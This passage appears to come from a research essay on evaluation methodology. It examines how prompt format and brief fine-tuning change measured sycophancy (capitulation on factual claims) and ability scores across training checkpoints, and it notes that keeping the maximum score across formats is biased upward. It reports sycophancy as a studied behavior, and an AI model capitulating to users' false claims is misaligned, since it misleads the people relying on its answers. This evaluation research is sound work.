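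Huang and Cai tested whether each checkpoint understood the task with a separate set of 102 stories that had clear verdicts, and flagged the checkpoints that couldn't tell right from wrong in them. They labeled the speakers in plain text, which base models can follow, and repeated many of the tests in each assistant's own chat format. The choice of format could change the conclusion. On factual claims, post-training lowered capitulation in Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter direct-answer model from 0.35 to 0.29 with plain labels, but raised it from 0.25 to 0.29 with the chat format. The difference came entirely from the base model, since the released model scored the same in both formats.

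*No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a 30-billion-parameter model, gives more evidence from tests of ability. On a set of programming problems, the format that produced the highest score changed during training. The team also gave 23 pretraining checkpoints brief supervised fine-tuning before testing them. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the average score of the untuned checkpoints stayed at about 65, while the average after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9.

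The learning rate was constant during this period, so decay can't explain the difference. However, the two averages cover different benchmarks, and the team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once. Rankings of the checkpoints before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.80 in the earlier part of training and 0.44 in the later part. The 0.80 correlation is partly due to general progress during training, which raised scores both before and after fine-tuning. These results come from one run and concern ability, but nothing suggests that behavior scores are less sensitive to format.

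Giving each checkpoint the same short round of fine-tuning would also make early checkpoints easier to test for sycophancy. Researchers would have to choose the example conversations carefully, because fine-tuning can make a model more sycophantic, as it did on Yang and colleagues' advice test. The results would describe how checkpoints behave after that specific fine-tuning, and repeating it with a second set of conversations would show whether the trend depends on which conversations were used.

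*No Second Run* proposes another remedy, which is to test each checkpoint in every available format and keep the highest score. This is reasonable for measuring what a model can do. For an unwanted behavior, the highest score is a worst case, which may be useful to know, but random errors push it upwards. With three formats that have the same true score and independent errors of 3 points, the highest result is 2.5 points too high on average. If the errors shrink as the model becomes more coherent, so does this excess, and the behavior will appear to decline even if the true score stays the same. Tracking each format separately through the whole run avoids the problem, if the early checkpoints can handle that format.
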